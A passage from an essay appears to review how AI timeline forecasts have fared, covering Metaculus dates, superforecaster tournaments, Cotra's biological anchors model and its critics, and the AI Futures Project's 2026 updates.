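Between October 2022 and July 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out, the Easy date moved about two years earlier and the Hard date moved about nine years earlier. Alexander nevertheless writes that the two models had little effect on the Easy date.

The July 2023 dates also fit poorly with his claim that all the methods put transformative AI 10 to 40 years away. The Easy date was then two and a half years off, and the Hard date about eight. Adding the expected one to five years puts the arrival of AI that beats humans at everything between 2027 and 2036. His range begins in 2033, so the Metaculus dates fall before it or near its early edge.

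Since then the dates have been much steadier. The Hard date has stayed between 2030 and 2033 in these snapshots, and the Easy date has drifted later. Alexander's complaint about wild swings fits the years he examined better than the years that followed.

The Easy date may now depend partly on whether anyone runs the tests. In 2022 the top-100 forecaster worried more about whether any particular AI would try them all than about whether one could pass them all within the decade. The limit on SAT exams in the training data is also hard to meet for models trained on much of the internet.

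The forecasts are still not entirely consistent. In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected superintelligent AI about 28 months after the Easy system, or around January 2030. That is ten months before they expected an AI to meet the Hard criteria, which include building the model car. It would be strange for a superintelligent AI to be unable to do that, although different people answered the questions and medians do not add up exactly.

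### How superforecasters and experts have done

Alexander assumed that Metaculus's weighting would capture the judgement of superforecasters. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters directly, in a tournament where 80 of them and 89 experts discussed threats to humanity. The tournament's question about advanced AI combined most of the Hard criteria with Montezuma's Revenge and left out the model car. The experts' median date was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060, 20 years after Metaculus's date for the more demanding Hard question.

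Hadshar reports that the superforecasters, like Grace's researchers, gave inconsistent answers to similar questions. In a follow-up survey, about 26% of them thought there was at least a 50% chance of AI that could cheaply replace human labour by 2070, but about 38% agreed that artificial general intelligence would arrive within 50 years, or by 2072.

Good forecasters also disagree about AI, so the forecast date depends on which superforecasters are chosen. Sempere belongs to a forecasting group called Samotsvety, which he describes as more bullish on AI than the institute's superforecasters. In January 2023 the group put the chance of general AI by 2030 at 31%.

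By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Four were about AI's scores on three tests and whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given these outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts. Superforecasters had given the gold medal a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%.

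Superforecasters and experts both expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individually, neither beat a formula that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but still did not beat the formula that extended the trend.

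The institute also found no clear link between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risks. Alexander hoped that near-term accuracy would show whose long-term forecasts to trust, but in this tournament it gave little guidance.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as the progress they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

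Todd joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel on AI in August 2025. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, predicting that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. AI scored 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July.

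The misses were largest in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of those problems in September 2026.

Todd did not choose his examples at random, and many of the misses may share one cause. Progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd put many of his early forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. That single mistake would have led a forecaster to underestimate progress on almost every test. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have much effect on employment or GDP.

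People who follow AI closely have sometimes forecast its progress well a year ahead. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, 421 volunteers predicted in early 2025 how AI would do by the end of that year. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also nearly right about a test of machine learning research, but too optimistic about a programming test. They underestimated the annualised revenue of three leading AI companies, expecting $16 billion when it reached $30.4 billion.

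Alexander now calls AI a "forecasting anomaly". By November 2026, AI systems built for forecasting had matched or beaten the best humans on ordinary questions. But Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of the year.

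## Cotra's model of computing power and the brain

Ajeya Cotra's model sets out every step of its forecast, so readers can find the assumption that produced the date and check it later. Survey respondents and tournament forecasters mostly give dates without their reasoning. Cotra posted her 169-page report for Open Philanthropy in September 2020. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) warned that her numbers were "very much in flux" because she had worked mostly on the structure, and she asked readers not to pass the main graphs around.

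Cotra defines transformative AI by its effect, whereas Alexander's definition depends on whether AI can do everything humans can. In an interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she said it would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Economic growth would be about ten times faster, and the economy would double every two and a half years. An AI could meet one definition but not the other. AI that automated science might transform the economy before it could fold laundry, and AI that could do every job might change little if governments kept it out of most of them. Cotra's date is the year when somebody could afford to train such a system, and building and deploying it would take longer.

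### From the brain to a training budget

Cotra measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as an addition or multiplication. Training GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP.

Alexander explained Cotra's method in *Biological Anchors*, a February 2022 post on Astral Codex Ten. The method begins with her colleague Joe Carlsmith's estimate that the brain performs between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP per second. The middle figure, 10^15, assumes about 10^15 connections between nerve cells, each firing about once a second and doing about one FLOP each time. Cotra assumed that AI would be ten times less efficient than the brain and would need 10^16. A Japanese supercomputer could already do 10^17, so by her estimate existing hardware was fast enough to run a human-level AI. Training one would take far more computation, but nobody knew how much.

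She therefore used six estimates, the biological anchors, and weighted them by plausibility. The table gives Alexander's rounded figures.

| Anchor | What it assumes training requires | FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a brain performs while growing up | 10^24 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting minutes or less | 10^30 | 20% |
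| Medium horizon | The same network, with tasks lasting hours | 10^33 | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same network, with tasks lasting years | 10^36 | 15% |
| Genome | A network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | The computation performed by all animals over evolutionary history | 10^41 | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%. Epoch AI explains that Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

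The horizon is how long an AI has to act before it can tell how well it did. With a slot machine this takes a second, but with a new company it might take ten years. An AI that can learn to write books one sentence at a time needs only a short horizon, but if it can learn only by finishing whole books, it needs a long one, and training takes thousands or millions of times more computing power.

For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplied the brain's 10^15 FLOP per second by about 10^9 seconds of childhood and adolescence. The result is only about ten times the computation used to train GPT-3, and Alexander thought that if so little were enough, laboratories would already have built human-level AI by accident. For the evolution anchor, she multiplied 10^16 seconds by 10^20 animals and 10^5 FLOP per second for each animal. This treats every animal as a nematode, a tiny worm, because other animals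 barely affect the total.

She then projected three trends. Training methods would double in efficiency every two to three years. A dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020, and that amount would double every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of GDP.

For example, an anchor of 10^33 FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars in 2020. If algorithmic efficiency and FLOP per dollar both double every two and a half years, each improves by a factor of 256 by 2040. The requirement falls to about 3.9 × 10^30 FLOP, and a dollar buys 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP. The largest budget by then is about $181 billion, which buys 4.6 × 10^30 FLOP, so training becomes affordable in about 2040.

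Cotra's full calculation gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Her median date is later than 2040 partly because she limited how far efficiency could improve, and partly because Alexander's figures are simplified. For example, her median for the lifetime anchor was about 10^28 FLOP, not 10^24.

Alexander changed several inputs at once, and the median moved only to about 2065. That makes the model look less sensitive to its inputs than it is, because he assumed that efficiency would improve faster but computing power would get cheaper more slowly, and the two changes partly cancelled out.

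### The 2022 update

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to 2040. Alexander calls this a 12-year shift, counting from the report's 2052, while Cotra counted ten years from her own earlier median of about 2050. She also raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%.

Her main reason was that she now required less of the AI. In 2020 she had pictured AI that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. She now thought it would be enough to automate most machine learning research, since that would soon produce AI able to do the rest. This narrower job also seemed easier to learn from short tasks, so she gave more weight to short horizons and added an anchor for a scaled-up language model. She also expected AI's commercial success to draw more money into research, and she corrected her figure for how much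 computation a dollar bought in 2020, which had been almost ten times too low.

News about AI came further down Cotra's list. Deep learning had kept improving with scale, as she had assumed it would, and progress on some tests had been faster than forecasters expected. Alexander had wanted an explicit model to withstand this kind of news, but most of her changes came from rethinking inputs she could have reconsidered at any time.

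Even so, the buzz may have influenced Cotra's rethinking. She said the changes came largely from thinking more and talking to people. She acknowledged that most of her social circle expected AI soon, and that for two years people had constantly told her that her dates were too late and almost never that they were too early.

Alexander credits Cotra with staying self-consistent, but readers of the update found it odd that her new probabilities implied a 3.75% chance of arrival in each year from 2036 to 2040, then only 1% a year through the 2040s. She replied that the numbers might shift if she thought longer, but defended their general shape, arguing that spending on training could not keep growing so quickly.

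### Yudkowsky's objection

Others had already used estimates of the brain's computing power to predict when AI would arrive. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10^13 operations per second. He expected supercomputers to match the brain by about 2010 and human-level AI to arrive with them. Supercomputers reached that level in 2008, but human-level AI did not come with them. In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil put the brain at 2 × 10^16 operations per second and predicted that a $1,000 computer would match it in 2023.

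The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky recounts both forecasts in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a dialogue in which he argues with imaginary versions of Moravec and Open Philanthropy. Cotra had corrected Moravec's most obvious mistake, which was to count the computation needed to run a mind but not to train it. Yudkowsky thinks the whole approach is wrong because only the available computing power can be read off a graph, and the date also depends on how much people know about building minds and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge.

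Yudkowsky compares computation with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. People can see that chips and brains use energy in completely different ways. He thinks they would say the same about computation if they understood it as well as they understand energy.

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that the model is a tool for informing forecasts, not a complete forecast. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he says he would take an analysis based on watts seriously if AI reliably improved as it used more power and had reached insect-like abilities at insect-like wattage. He thinks computation has roughly that record. This answers the analogy with watts well, but we can't infer how much computation human-level AI needs from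 a reliable link between computation and ability.

Yudkowsky also objects to the assumption that better methods reduce the computation needed at a steady rate, halving it every two to three years. That rate implies that researchers using the methods of 2006 could have matched the AI of 2021 with about fifty times as much computing power, which he doesn't believe.

Evidence from chess partly supports both sides. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped Cotra with the report, looked at what it would take to win the 1995 computer chess championship. Modern software would have cut the computation needed about 50-fold, while modern hardware would have cut the cost more than 1,000-fold. Hardware therefore looks more important for reaching the 1995 standard, but Christiano thinks software is far more important for reaching the 2015 standard, because the old programs basically cannot scale that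 far.

Yudkowsky argues that Cotra's model probably overestimates the computing power needed, and so puts the date too late, because it is based on today's methods. Researchers look for methods that need less computing power and rarely forget the ones they have. He also notes that her date was about 30 years away, as Platt's Law predicts. He declined to give a probability distribution of his own, but said his behaviour implied a median well before 2050.

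Alexander's 2022 post includes a parody of the method. A Victorian scientist notices that the moon travels through space, and concludes that ships will too once they are as big as the moon. If ships double in length every 18 years from 1858, they will reach that size in 2052. But Alexander was impressed by the researcher Carl Shulman's argument that new methods tend to appear once there is enough computing power to discover them. He was also impressed by comparisons in which nature usually outperformed human technology by a few factors of ten rather than by some unknowable amount. He decided that the report deserved more than "literally zero" weight. Its date was close to the average of what he already believed, so it hardly changed his mind.

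### Alexander's regrading

Four years later, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander concluded that Cotra got most of the model right but one input badly wrong. He relied on a 2025 analysis by John Crox, which compared the model's growth rates with Epoch AI's data. Crox assessed a 2023 version by Tom Davidson, who had added the effect of AI speeding up AI research and moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043.

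Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gain from more efficient training methods, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They expected efficiency to improve by 30% a year, but it tripled each year. Computing power also grew somewhat faster than they expected, partly because companies trained their models for longer. In proportional terms, efficiency accounts for about three-quarters of the underestimate.

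Alexander puts the distance the model had to cover at about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10^12. At constant growth, the number of years needed is 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor:

- at 3.6-fold a year, 12 / 0.556 ≈ 22 years, or 2042 if counted from 2020
- at 10.7-fold a year, 12 / 1.029 ≈ 12 years, or 2032

This simplifies the model, in which growth slows over time and the requirement is a wide range rather than one number. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's full model, it gave a date of 2030.

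Cotra took her efficiency estimate mainly from a study of six image-recognition systems. Between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to match the 2012 system halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers cannot practise directly on a task that no machine can yet do. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 image system was an easy task. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

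The main problem was that the study was a poor guide to progress at the frontier, not that Cotra adjusted its result. Even with the 16-month figure unadjusted, effective compute would have grown about 4.7-fold a year, and twelve orders of magnitude would have taken 18 years.

The model was also too confident, giving less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those now typically forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety lab Apollo Research had pointed out that this was because Cotra used single values instead of ranges for the rates at which efficiency and prices would improve. A range wide enough to include efficiency tripling each year would have put much more probability on the 2030s.

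### Was it only one bad input?

A critic on the forum LessWrong rejected this defence. The critic argued that estimating how much computation human-level AI needs was the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Rough estimates work when each guess is off by a factor of two or so, because the errors partly cancel. But averaging does not help when some of the guesses are irrelevant, and the critic thought the computation performed by nematodes was irrelevant to building AI.

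Alexander had already answered that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the date. Recent growth rates strengthen his point. At 10.7-fold growth a year, each order of magnitude takes about a year. Starting from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP in 2020, developers would pass the lifetime anchor in 2021 and the evolution anchor in about 2037, if growth could continue that long. So the anchors can't be the main reason Cotra's date was decades away. But if any figure between 10^24 and 10^41 leads to a date before 2040, the forecast depends almost entirely on the growth rate rather than the biology.

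Another problem came to light only in 2026, when Alexander shared a comment by David Schneider-Joseph in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had estimated that the AI methods of 2020 were about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, give or take one. Her reference points included comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph noticed that most of these comparisons had little to do with the AI methods of 2020 and would have given a very similar answer 20 years earlier or later. Alexander asked whether everyone had missed this.

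The objection is serious because an estimate that would have been the same in 2000 and 2020 conflicts with the model's own assumptions. If efficiency doubles every two and a half years, it improves by 2.4 orders of magnitude in 20 years, so the estimate must be wrong by more than Cotra's stated margin in at least one of those two years. At recent growth rates, an error of that size would move the date by only two or three years, so it does not explain why her forecast was so late. But it does count against Alexander's view that everything apart from growth was more or less correct.

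The LessWrong critic also disputed Alexander's claim that no new paradigm has appeared. Since 2024, developers have improved their AI models by letting them compute for longer before answering. The critic thinks this is the kind of change Yudkowsky expected and that it explains much of the recent speed-up. Alexander thinks it was too small to undermine Cotra's model. Faster growth in effective compute is enough to explain the missed date, but the gains from longer computing show that AI can improve in ways that a forecast of training runs leaves out.

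Yudkowsky commented under the critic's post that any bureaucracy can get someone to write a 169-page report, and that the author will be sincere but will somehow reach a conclusion that does not shock the bureaucracy. An Astral Codex Ten reader made the milder charge that Cotra might have adjusted some other input to keep the date sounding reasonable if she had estimated efficiency correctly.

Alexander replied that Cotra had little room to do this, because only one study of efficiency existed. In fact, she cited a second, by Katja Grace, but it also pointed to slower progress than occurred. The reader answered that Cotra's 2022 update shows that many other inputs could have produced an earlier date. Daniel Kokotajlo recalls changing the inputs in her spreadsheet to ones he believed and getting a median of around 2030. As the reader admitted, nobody can show that social pressure determined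 Cotra's inputs, but someone with different beliefs could use the same model to reach a date two decades earlier.

### The forecasts now

Cotra has moved her forecasts earlier again since 2022. She has given about a 25% chance by 2028, and 50% by 2031 or 2032, for a milestone weaker than transformative AI. In her 2020 model, the chance of transformative AI by those dates was about 5% and 10%.

Kokotajlo now works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027*, which Alexander co-wrote. The group still forecasts growth in effective compute but no longer bases its estimates on biology. It first used the length of the coding tasks that AI could complete to estimate how much effective compute AI would need to replace programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge that nobody knows what length would be enough.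 They have added estimates based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up those companies' engineers.

AI Futures Project's dates have moved earlier during 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

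In November, the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speedup. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All of them now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of one before 2029 at 50%. An AI company with such a system would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. This standard is close to the lower bar Cotra adopted in 2022, but it does not require AI to do everything humans can do.
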